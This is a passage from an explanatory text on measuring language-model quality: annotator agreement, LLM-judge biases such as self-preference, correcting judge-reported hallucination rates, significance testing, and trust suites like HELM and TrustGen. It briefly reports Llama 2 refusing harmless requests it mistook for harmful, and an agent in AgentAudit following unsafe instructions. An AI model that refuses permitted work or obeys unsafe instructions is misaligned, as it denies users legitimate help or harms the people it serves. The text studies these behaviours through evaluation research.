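$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. (Brennan–Prediger kappa, which Bean and colleagues used, instead assumes that all labels are equally likely.) Suppose two annotators check 100 summaries from a good model and 100 from a poor one, and each flags the same number as the other:

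| | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "unsupported" | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| **Raw agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 82% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.44 | 0.80 |

For the good model, the annotators flagged 15 summaries between them but agreed on only five. Raw agreement was still 90%, but most of that came from summaries that were obviously fine.

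Kappa can also mislead, because it varies with the share of summaries that are unsupported even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose each annotator correctly labels 90% of unsupported summaries and 95% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the summaries are unsupported, the annotators will agree on about 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. If only 5% are unsupported, agreement rises to about 90% but kappa falls to 0.41. Kappas from collections with very different shares of unsupported summaries are therefore not comparable, and a team should publish the full table of counts. It should also measure agreement before the annotators discuss their labels, because agreement reached through discussion, as in FaithCoT-Bench, does not show how well two people would agree on a new case.

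Some disagreements between annotators are slips that a second look fixes, and some come from vague instructions and need a clearer rule. Others remain because both annotators have a point. If the leaflet allows three tablets "a day" and the summary allows three "in 24 hours", most readers will see no difference, but a pharmacist may notice that the leaflet's wording could permit three tablets late in the evening and three more after midnight. A majority vote would hide this disagreement by marking the summary right or wrong. It is better to keep contested items separate and score them both ways. If all annotators pass 150 of 200 summaries, all fail 30 and disagree on 20, the model's score is between 75% and 85%, and this evidence doesn't show whether a rival at 80% is better or worse.

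Stored answers can be wrong too, and this distorts some measures more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Restricting the test to tasks with verified answers improved nearly all the agents' measured ability to predict their own success. The reason is that if five of 100 stored answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with 99% confidence scores 95%. Its measured accuracy is only slightly too low, but the model looks overconfident when it is in fact almost perfectly calibrated.

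Human labels are not always better than a judge's. In an experiment by the research organisation RAND, a language model that graded answers with a single marking scheme matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. More elaborate set-ups, including one that split the scheme into separate criteria, did worse. For a leaflet about kidney disease, labels from a few pharmacists are probably a better reference than those from many people without medical training.

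### Does the judge agree with people?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published the guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The network advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to check the grader for bias, because overall agreement can be good even if the grader systematically favours certain answers.

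A judge that compares two answers may favor an answer because it comes first or second. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who reported this bias in 2023, along with preferences for long answers and for answers the judge wrote itself. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the order of the answers could change a ranking, and Shi and colleagues developed more direct tests in 2025. A tester can run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

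Length can be checked in a similar way, by adding sentences with no content, as Ramprasad and Wallace did with consistency scorers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a judge's tendency to favour its own answers grew with answer length on HealthBench, which covers health conversations, and on LiveCodeBench, which covers programming. One explanation it considers is that longer answers are harder to evaluate, which leaves more room for bias.

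Researchers disagree about how strong self-preference is and where it comes from. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall, favoured their own. The comparison with other judges matters because a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this point and notes that earlier studies often counted such verdicts as bias.

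Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result when judges scored selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. They raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. But the medical judges favoured their own answers without being told which were theirs. Both findings could be true if judges respond to features of their own writing, which selections do not contain. The rubric study offers some support for this explanation, with a self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench of 1.88 (1 means no bias) for answers that a judge recognised as its own.

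Testers should therefore hide model names from the judge, but that won't remove the bias if the text reveals which model wrote it. A judge from another company is safer but may not be neutral. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models of the same family and models that behave similarly. Testers have to measure the remaining bias on answers that people have labelled.

### Correcting the reported rate

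Suppose a judge catches 90% of hallucinated answers and clears 95% of sound ones, and reports that a model hallucinates in 20% of its answers. That 20% includes false alarms and leaves out the hallucinations the judge missed. If $h$ is the true rate, $r$ the reported one, $q_1$ the share of hallucinations the judge catches (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of sound answers it clears (its specificity), then

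$$r=q_1h+(1-q_0)(1-h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{r+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}=\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.85}=17.6\%.$$

Of 1,000 answers, about 176 contain hallucinations, and the judge flags 159 of them. It also flags 41 of the 824 sound answers, so it flags 200 in total.

Rogan and Gladen derived this formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to judge models and showed that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates hallucination rates below one third and understates higher ones. The distortion is severe for a very good model. The judge reports 5.9% when the true rate is 1% and 6.7% when it is 2%, so a developer who halves the number of hallucinations sees the reported rate fall by less than one point.

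The tester has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Those estimates are uncertain, so Lee and colleagues include them in the margin of error. With $m_1$ hallucinated and $m_0$ sound answers in the calibration set and $n$ answers in the test, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat h)=\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-h)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+h^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}.$$

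With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 sound and 100 hallucinated answers, the 95% interval is 17.6% plus or minus 5.2 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the calibration set would give a margin of only 2.9 points. Most of the difference comes from the sound answers, which are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then deciding how many answers of each kind to add. Here, using 150 sound and 50 hallucinated answers reduces the margin to 4.8 points with no extra labelling. If annotators look for hallucinations only among answers the judge has flagged, the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

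The same formula applies to FACTS Grounding, where the two judges passed on average about 78% of the responses that people considered grounded and 42% of those they did not. The formula corrects a reported score of 70% to (0.70 − 0.42)/0.36, or 78%, close to the 79% that people passed in the validation sample. But because the denominator is small, each point of error in the reported score becomes almost three points after correction.

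### When the correction fails

The denominator, $J=q_1+q_0-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When $J$ is close to 0, small estimation errors can change the corrected rate greatly.

A less obvious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose models A and B both hallucinate in 20% of their answers. The judge passes 95% of sound answers from either model, but flags 90% of A's hallucinations and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The measured hallucination rates are then 22% for A and 16% for B. If the tester measured the judge's error rates on A's answers and uses them to correct both results, the corrected rates are 20% for A and 12.9% for B, which widens the false gap from six points to about seven.

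Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much worse cases in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was actually 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and gave these results:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
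|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Anyone who trusted the second row would have concluded with high confidence that the better model was far worse. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3, so a judge does not always give higher scores to models from its own family.

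PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from human labels on a sample of the tested model's own answers and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat h=\bar y+\lambda(r_{\text{test}}-r_{\text{sample}}).$$

Suppose people find hallucinations in 18% of the sample ($\bar y$), and the judge flags 22% of the sample but 20% of the whole test. The sample evidently had a slightly higher hallucination rate than the whole test. With $\lambda=0.8$, the estimate is 18 + 0.8 × (20 − 22), or 16.4%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

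Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works if the calibration set contains a different share of correct answers from the test, whereas methods such as PPI++ can then be biased. Their proof assumes that a judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's data show how badly that assumption can fail. It is most plausible for simple errors such as a wrong number, and least plausible when one model writes in a style that the judge finds convincing. FACTS Grounding may be another failure, since the correction above turns GPT-5.1's 50% into 22%, which is hard to believe next to 77% for GPT-5. (The calculation ignores responses disqualified as unhelpful, but they would have to be very numerous to explain that gap.)

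Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. These figures can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. Comparing two models with separate labels for each costs twice as much, but separate labels are hard to avoid if the result is close. Because both corrections assume the human labels are correct, the annotators have to resolve or set aside contested items first.

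### Is the difference larger than chance?

Few benchmark papers check this, only 16.0% in the review by Bean and colleagues. Suppose model A answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and model B 79%. If the questions are a random sample of those that could have been asked, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{500}+\frac{0.79\times0.21}{500}}=0.025.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3 points plus or minus 4.9, or from −1.9 to +7.9. By this calculation, B could easily be the better model.

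That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question when both answered the same ones. Some questions are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. If only A is right on $n_A$ of the $n$ questions and only B on $n_B$, the standard error becomes

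$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A+n_B-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}}.$$

The same totals of 410 and 395 right answers can arise in different ways:

| | Models mostly agree | Models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 380 | 350 |
| Only A right | 30 | 60 |
| Only B right | 15 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 45 |
| **95% interval for A's lead (points)** | +0.4 to +5.6 | −1.0 to +7.0 |

The evidence on the left favours A, while the evidence on the right is still inconclusive. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, so teams should publish results for each question. Pairing also reduces the number of questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of three points, an unpaired test would need about 2,700 questions, while a paired test with the agreement on the left would need about 780.

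Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Five wordings of one question are not, because a model that doesn't know the dose will probably get all five wrong. If a test has $k$ wordings of each question and the results of two wordings have a correlation of $r$, the true standard error is the usual one multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If a model scores 82% on 100 questions, each asked in five wordings, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points because it assumes 500 independent answers. If results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.0 points. With a correlation of 1, it is 3.8 points, the same as for 100 questions asked once. A simple remedy is to average the results for each question and treat each average as one result. Miller gives a general formula for groups of unequal size.

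Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the usual estimate. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Claims from the same conversation should also be grouped. HalluHard's 1,500 claims in a field come from 100 conversations, so the standard error of a 30% hallucination rate could range from 1.2 percentage points, if the claims are independent, to 4.6, if the claims in each conversation are all right or all wrong.

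Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from a model's randomness, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller advises against switching off the randomness to reduce noise. He gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Without randomness, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The variance between questions triples, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

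None of these intervals covers the error from choices the tester made only once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that standard intervals ignore the effects of prompt wording, the model's randomness setting and the choice of judge, which can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Adding questions makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around a result that another reasonable prompt or judge would have changed. The tester has to vary these choices and report how much the score changes.

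### Guidance from NIST and others

NIST opened its draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, for comments until the end of March 2026. Its third group of practices covers analysis and reporting. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, under the draft, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and should not generalise beyond what a benchmark covers. The Princeton researchers supported this but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, barely improved.

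A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced the report in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a pharmacy stocks 200 medicines and tests a model on all 200 leaflets, it needs only benchmark accuracy, and enough repeated runs can make the interval very narrow. If those leaflets stand for thousands of others, the interval must also allow for the choice of leaflets, and more runs can't remove that uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

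NIST also applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rest on more assumptions. They also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a simple table-reading task and a formal logic task, but they were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question. Brittlebench makes the same distinction between item difficulty and brittleness.

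In August 2026 NIST added *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations to assemble their own assessments from several kinds of test. The centre behind AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

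### A checklist for reading another team's score

1. Find out who labelled the answers and how often they agreed before any discussion. Look for the counts behind the kappa and for what the team did with contested items.
2. Read some of the questions that nearly every model got wrong, since faulty stored answers tend to collect there.
3. Check which judge and prompt the team used, whether the judge could see model names, and whether it belongs to the same family as a tested model.
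4. Look for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers. If the team gives neither, the score is a count of the judge's verdicts and may be far from the true rate.
5. If the team corrected the score, see whether it measured the judge separately for each model. Distrust a ranking if $J$ is low or differs much between the models.
6. Count the independent questions, passages or conversations, and ignore the number of rows in the results file.
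7. Look for a confidence interval and what it covers: the choice of questions, repeated runs, the calibration labels or all three. If there is none, the margin for a plain percentage on $n$ independent questions is at most about $100/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 4.5 points for 500 questions.
8. For a comparison between models, ask for the paired difference or for the results on each question.
9. Ask whether the ranking survives another reasonable prompt and another judge.

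## Combining the criteria in one evaluation programme

A pharmacy choosing a model for its leaflets may have a robustness score, a consistency score and several others for each candidate. Joint suites collect such scores for many models. Their designers decide which criteria to include, which tasks to use and whether to add up the results. These decisions can change which model ranks first, even if every individual score is accurate.

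### How HELM chose its criteria

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how they chose the criteria for HELM at Stanford University. They went through the calls for papers and subject lists of AI conferences and noted every quality that researchers there wanted in a system. This gave 32 criteria, which they sorted by what a tester needs in order to measure them:

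| What the tester needs | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how developers made the model | 9 | Privacy, training efficiency |
| A model with a particular structure | 2 | Explainability, provenance |
| Access to more than inputs and outputs | 1 | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the system around the model | 4 | Security, transparency |
| Knowledge of the social setting | 9 | Accountability, user experience |
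| Inputs and outputs only | 7 | Accuracy, robustness |

HELM kept the seven criteria in the last row: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It dropped interpretability because it "requires more than blackbox access". Excluding criteria on this basis was practical, because only ten of the 30 models in the first edition were open, but it selects criteria by how easily outsiders can measure them. Researchers' interest in interpretability was as widespread as their interest in robustness, since each appears on the lists of six of the nine groups of conferences.

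That reason is weaker now than it was in 2022. Planted-hint tests need only prompts and replies, so a suite that follows HELM's rule could include a disclosure rate. It would still have to leave out tests that alter a model's activations.

Factual consistency is not among the 32 criteria. Liang and colleagues scored it as part of summarisation, using SummaC and QAFactEval on two collections of news articles. They found that automatic scores on these collections largely did not reflect differences in quality they had observed themselves. They tested factuality with TruthfulQA, where it counted as accuracy.

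Earlier suites usually tested accuracy on one group of datasets and other criteria, such as toxicity, on separate ones. HELM was designed to measure all seven criteria on each of 16 main tasks so that trade-offs would be visible, and it covers 98 of the 112 combinations. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation tasks. No main task therefore has both a robustness score and a factual-consistency score, so HELM cannot show whether a summariser starts inventing things when its source contains typos.

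The HELM evaluation took 17.4 million queries, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models, and 19,500 hours of processor time. Previously, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's main tasks. HELM raised this to 96.0% and tested every model under the same conditions.

Testing models under the same conditions can still favour one over another. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Meta's OPT scored 58.6% and an Anthropic model 55.8% when the testers presented each answer option separately and adjusted for how common its wording was. When they listed the options together, as in an exam, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%. With the best format for each, the Anthropic model leads by 11 points. A suite that uses one format for every model therefore partly measures how well that format suits each model.

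HELM later grew into a general software framework. Its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists many leaderboards, some for domains such as medicine and finance and others for single aspects such as world knowledge and regulatory compliance. It still gives efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of measures beyond accuracy, but the standard benchmarks it names (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and WildBench) mainly test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. More specialised work, such as a benchmark of reasoning over tables, still tests robustness. The framework entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which usually means repairs but little new development.

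### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite, examined GPT models from eight perspectives. Three concern robustness to adversarial inputs, unfamiliar data and misleading worked examples in the prompt. The other five are toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and machine ethics (whether a model recognises that an action is wrong). None of the eight covers factuality or factual consistency. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a successor for models that produce or interpret video, includes hallucination among its five dimensions.

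*TRUSTLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from the previous five years and derived eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tested the first six but only discussed transparency and accountability, which are hard to test with prompts because they depend on what a developer discloses and who answers for mistakes. HELM had excluded both for similar reasons.

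TrustLLM tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 on more than 30 datasets. Models that were better at ordinary tasks were generally also more trustworthy, and commercial models mostly did better than open ones. Llama 2 was an exception that came close to the commercial models, but it also refused harmless requests that it mistook for harmful ones. Models gave noticeably more truthful answers when they could use outside sources. GPT-4 was the best model at recognising stereotypes, but it was right only 65% of the time.

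Suites use the same names for different sets of tests. TrustLLM's truthfulness dimension includes hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model corrects a false statement in the question. Other testers use such false statements to measure robustness. Truthfulness scores from two suites are therefore comparable only if both suites use the same tests.

### TrustGen's renewable tests

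Many of the same researchers built TrustGen, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* introduced in 2025. Fixed tests become outdated and their items can end up in training data, so TrustGen generates new items in three steps.

First, software gathers raw material from existing datasets, the web or a language model, and another program turns it into test items. For example, given the rule that it is uncivilised to spit in public, a model might write the question "Is spitting in public considered good behavior?" The right answer, "No", comes from the rule, so the model that writes the question does not determine the correct answer. Finally, a language model varies the item by paraphrasing it, changing its length or turning it from multiple choice into an open question. People check whether each item's meaning has shifted and whether it still tests what it should.

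The human check makes the items more reliable but limits how often evaluators can renew them. Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 80 on one edition and a later model scores 85 on the next, the second edition may be easier. Running the older model on both editions, as with the twin tests for contamination, would show how much of the lead comes from a difference in difficulty between them.

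To calculate a total, TrustGen converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. It averages the tasks within each part of a dimension, then the parts, then the dimensions. The results cover eight models that produce images from text, 19 language models and ten models that interpret images. Huang, Gao and colleagues later presented the platform in *TrustGen* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The table shows four of the seven dimensions and the total for six of the language models, all of which developers have since replaced:

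| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Robustness | Advanced AI risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.5 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

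The researchers conclude that open models are no longer as untrustworthy as people commonly believe, and Llama's total supports this. They also conclude that the gap between leading models has narrowed. All 19 totals lie between 74.9 and 82.8, and the top four are within 0.4 points of one another. The published totals have no margins of error, so the order of those four means little.

The results also seem to contain a mistake. For 16 of the 19 language models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places, which can hardly be a coincidence. If someone copied the fairness scores into the privacy column, fairness counts twice for those models. Both o1 models have separate privacy scores, which are much higher than their fairness scores. Without the privacy column, o1-mini drops from first place to sixth and GPT-4o comes first. If the fairness column is the wrong one,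 o1-mini stays first. A reader who saw only the totals could not have noticed the problem.

### Programmes in China and in other languages

Baidu has developed tools and tests for robustness, interpretability and factual consistency, but has not combined them into one score. Its open-source toolkit TrustAI looks for the evidence behind a model's prediction, either in the words of the input or in the training examples, and helps developers correct the weaknesses it reveals. Qianyan, also called LUGE, is a collection of Chinese datasets and competitions that Baidu organises with academic societies, with separate tasks for each of the three properties.

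Interpretability is easier to include in Qianyan than in HELM because Qianyan's entrants run their own systems and can submit rationales along with predictions. But different systems enter different tasks, so the results rarely show how one model does on all three properties.

In 2023 the AI company SenseTime and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a report on the trustworthiness of large models. It surveys principles and practice, so it helps an organisation decide what to check but does not rank models.

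Most of the joint suites described so far test mainly in English, but a pharmacy with Persian-speaking patients would need results in Persian. XTRUST covers ten languages, and EPT tests trustworthiness in Persian. TrustLDM extends this kind of testing to diffusion models, which produce output by gradually refining noise or masked text.

### Whether the criteria measure different things

A suite with seven criteria gives less information than it seems to if all seven rank the models in the same order. Liang and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness in HELM. These correlations are partly a result of the scoring, because HELM's robustness score is a form of worst-case accuracy. A model that gets few questions right in their original form therefore cannot score well on robustness.

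The correlation has large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% in the worst case. To separate robustness from general ability, a suite can also publish the share of originally correct answers that remain correct after the changes. For this model, that share would be at most 38.9/72.6, or about 54%, if each answer were scored simply as right or wrong.

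Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, offer a way to measure how much overlap there is in a suite. They look for the main axes along which models' scores vary. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation along axis $i$, the effective dimensionality is

$$\text{ED}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If two axes each carry half the variation, ED is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one carries 90% and the other 10%, ED is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six capability benchmarks, one axis carried 75.6% of the variation among 4,576 models, and ED was only 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so an equally weighted average counted whatever they share twice.

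ED depends on the models being compared because, as Kearns showed, differences in size alone can make benchmarks correlate. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over stories. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. A pharmacy usually chooses among a few models of similar strength, so correlations within such a group are more relevant to it.

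Their work covers capability benchmarks, but the TrustGen results allow a similar check on trust criteria. Across the 19 language models, the correlation between truthfulness and robustness is about −0.04. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but the two scores clearly do not follow a single ranking by general ability.

When two criteria are nearly unrelated, no total can represent both well. If the correlation between them is $r$, the highest correlation that any single score can have with both at once is

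$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

This is about 0.69 for truthfulness and robustness in TrustGen, but only 0.42 for MATH and MuSR in the smaller group. If the criteria agree closely, adding them into a total loses little information, but one of them would have been almost as useful by itself.

### One total or a profile

Liang and colleagues decided against a single HELM score. One model is rarely better than another on every criterion and task, so someone has to judge which differences matter, and they doubted that any formula could reflect everyone's values. They acknowledged the drawback that a large table of results can overwhelm the people who need it. They also accepted that single numbers can be useful, and compared them to gross domestic product and calories.

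The practical argument for a total score is that a buyer usually has to pick one model. Separate scores also let developers choose the ones that suit them, as *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) points out. The paper cites a team that called its network intrusion detector more dependable than existing ones based on performance, complexity and scalability. The detector performed best, but several rivals were less complex and the team had not tested any of them for scalability.

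A composite score hides why a model failed. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives AI agents a trust score from 0 to 100, averaged over nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.1 and GPT-5 scored 80.6. Sarvam 105B scored 57.6, mostly because it followed unsafe instructions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.7 because it often failed to finish the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.6, mainly because it used its tools incorrectly. A company that compared only these scores would choose Sarvam over Llama, even though it could tolerate unfinished tasks if a person takes over but could not accept an agent that follows unsafe instructions.

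In a plain average, a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. Among the image generators tested in TrustGen, CogView-3-Plus has the highest overall score, 75.0, and DALL-E 3 has 72.5. DALL-E 3 is far ahead on safety, 94.0 against 71.0, but CogView-3-Plus makes up the difference on privacy and fairness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalises uneven results more heavily. It puts the two almost level, at 70.1 for CogView-3-Plus and 69.9 for DALL-E 3. If only the lowest score counts, DALL-E 3 ranks higher, with 44.8 against 32.1.

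Ranking models by how often they outscore other models avoids adding up scores on different scales. HELM does this separately for each criterion. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons with other models, over all tasks, in which it scores higher. But a win by a tenth of a point counts the same as a win by 40 points, and the win rate depends on which other models are included.

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A is ahead. The tester then adds two models that lose to both A and B on those two tasks. On the third task, B comes first, the new models come next and A comes last. A has now won six of its nine comparisons and B seven, so B is ahead, although neither model's scores have changed.

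### How weights can reverse a ranking

A weighted total multiplies each score $s_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds the results:

$$T=\sum_k w_ks_k,\qquad\sum_k w_k=1.$$

Suppose two pharmacies are choosing between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using only TrustGen's scores for truthfulness and robustness. The first sees no reason to favour either criterion and weights them equally. The second expects its patients to send messages full of typos, so it gives robustness twice the weight of truthfulness.

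| | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 67.96 | 59.70 |
| Robustness | 94.00 | 99.36 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **80.98** | 79.53 |
| **Total with robustness doubled** | 85.32 | **86.14** |

Both weightings are defensible, but they lead to different choices. o1-preview is ahead by 8.26 points on truthfulness and behind by 5.36 on robustness. The totals are equal when robustness has a weight of 8.26/(8.26 + 5.36), or about 61%. Publishing this break-even point is more helpful than naming a winner, because a buyer then only has to decide whether robustness deserves more or less than 61% of the weight.

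With more criteria, a tester can try many random weightings and count how often each model wins. When Sha and Zhao did this for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the winner changed 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

Equal weighting is also a choice, and it may still give the criteria unequal weights. Robustness is one of seven dimensions in TrustGen's total for language models, so its weight is one seventh. Truthfulness has the same weight, but it is split among hallucination, sycophancy and honesty, which leaves hallucination with one twenty-first. Robustness therefore counts three times as much as hallucination because of how the designers grouped their tests, although they may not have intended that ranking.

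Differences in spread have a similar effect. Truthfulness scores for the 19 language models span less than ten points, while scores for advanced AI risk, which concerns dangers from highly capable systems, span almost 35. A dimension with a wider spread has more influence on the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total is 4.1 points below GPT-4o's, and advanced AI risk accounts for 3.9 of those points. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of its dimension would even out this influence, but it would also magnify small differences that may be noise, and the totals would change whenever someone added a model.

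Some failures are too serious for any other score to offset. A pharmacy could reject every model that gives the wrong dose in more than one summary in 1,000 before weighing robustness, completeness and cost. To be 95% confident that a model's true error rate is below that limit, the pharmacy would need to test about 3,000 independent summaries, even if none of them contained a dosing error.

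## Using the scores in regulation and developers' reports

A pharmacy can set its own limit on dosing errors and choose a test to match, but regulators write for many kinds of system, so they describe the properties in general terms and leave most of the testing to others. Two influential texts are the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024.

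### The wording of the two texts

The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is an argument against averaging them into one score. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change.

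NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable" and borrows its definition from an international standard, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance" in varied circumstances. Under a literal reading, the summariser that writes "four a day" for every version of the leaflet is robust, because its performance never changes. But NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings, which an invariance test doesn't measure.

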